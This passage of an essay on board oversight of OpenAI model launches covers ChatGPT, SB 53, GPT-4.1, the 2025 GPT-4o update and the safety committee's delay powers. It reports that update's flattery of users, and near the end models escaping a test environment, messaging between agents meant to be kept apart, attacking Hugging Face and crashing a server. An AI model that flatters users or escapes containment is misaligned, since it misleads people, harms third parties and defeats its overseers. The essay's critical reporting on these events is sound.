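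ChatGPT went from staff use to public use on 30 November 2022, so under these rules it should have had a review. OpenAI could have skipped the review by treating the chatbot as the same model that developers already had, or by saying that the rules cover only its most capable models, which no longer included GPT-3.5 once GPT-4 existed. Most likely, though, staff would have reviewed it much as they did in 2022, but with stricter procedures and more time to follow them.

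That doesn't put a launch before directors. A fuller summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage and that the board's committee oversees these decisions. The word "may" allows for launches that even the internal group doesn't see. Neither summary gives a point at which the committee must hear about a release. OpenAI is much more exact about stopping a research model's output, which it can do within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

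Safety cases would be even less likely to put such a launch before OpenAI's overseers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT, but on a model that was no longer its best. The documents would also have covered the training rather than the launch, which executives decided on later. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now they are more a goal than a rule.

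### "Substantially modified" in California law

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. OpenAI's own rules have no such trigger. The legislature didn't define "substantially modified" and left large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification qualifies.

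The act covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³, roughly 300 times fewer, and GPT-3.5 was almost certainly far below the threshold too. If GPT-3.5 had been above it, the extra dialogue training might have made ChatGPT a substantially modified version, but a new website for an unchanged model would not have counted as one. Either way, the developer can publish the report on the day of release and does not have to warn directors first, so OpenAI's directors could have learned about ChatGPT from the report at the same time as everyone else.

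OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The framework uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model, so it would almost certainly not have covered GPT-3.5. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### Two releases in April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the public report on capabilities and risks that it usually issues with a new model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI already offered.

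In 2022, GPT-3.5 had also gone to developers before the general public. By the reasoning OpenAI used for GPT-4.1, ChatGPT was not a frontier model either, because GPT-4 was better and had finished training. Heidecke's other reason, that GPT-4.1 added no new way of interacting with a model, would not have applied to ChatGPT, because chat was new to nearly everyone who tried it. OpenAI was explaining only why GPT-4.1 had no system card, and the committee may have heard about the model anyway. But executives who tell the public that a new model is not frontier may not describe it to the committee as major.

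The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is a harder case. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week when OpenAI adjusted the model behind it, and the model became excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because users in the trial seemed to like the update. It had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it beforehand.

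Probably no rule in the table would have brought that update to directors before release, except the approval right, which then rested on the committee's existing practice. The update was a small revision of an existing model and had no new dangerous capability. OpenAI promised afterwards to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems like flattery as reasons to stop one. Those are sensible changes, but they concern decisions by staff, and OpenAI's account of the episode does not mention the committee.

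A better notice rule might not have covered this update either. The update reached no new audience and departed from no known plan, so it would not have met either of the tests that would have required notice of ChatGPT. Prompt reports when something goes wrong are a more realistic protection here than advance notice.

### What the committee has done

The committee has used its power to delay. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of the Musk trial for 12 May 2026, in which Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had on many other occasions asked for more information "prior to final review", which had ended up causing a delay. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

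Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that directors now see some models before the public does. "Final review" suggests a regular step before release, at least for important models. A committee that can delay a release just by asking questions has real influence. The 2022 board had no such review step, and Kolter's committee is a clear improvement for a launch like GPT-4's.

The quoted testimony is less reassuring about small launches. It doesn't identify the models or give the reasons for the delays, and because it concerns models that had already reached the committee, it can't show how many releases never did. Christiano (2026), a well-known safety researcher who joined the committee that September, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can verify very little about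 its launches.

The committee also depends on management for most of what it knows, as the 2022 board did. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help them oversee the company. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaign is a committed critic of OpenAI, which may give the committee help that it hasn't announced. Still, directors with no staff would find it hard to discover a launch that management hadn't mentioned.

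The public record for 2026 contains little about what directors knew before any particular release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That was after Kolter's testimony, so it can't be one of the two delays he mentioned. The report does not mention the committee, and management may have made the decision alone.

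The fullest account of how information moves inside OpenAI in 2026 concerns a security failure. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, warning signs had appeared by 12 May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. A team at the company noticed that month but did not understand how serious it was. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop testing. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

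OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The staff who saw them may have thought they weren't worth a director's time, as Altman may have thought about ChatGPT's launch. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and the lawsuit may reveal what the directors heard and when.
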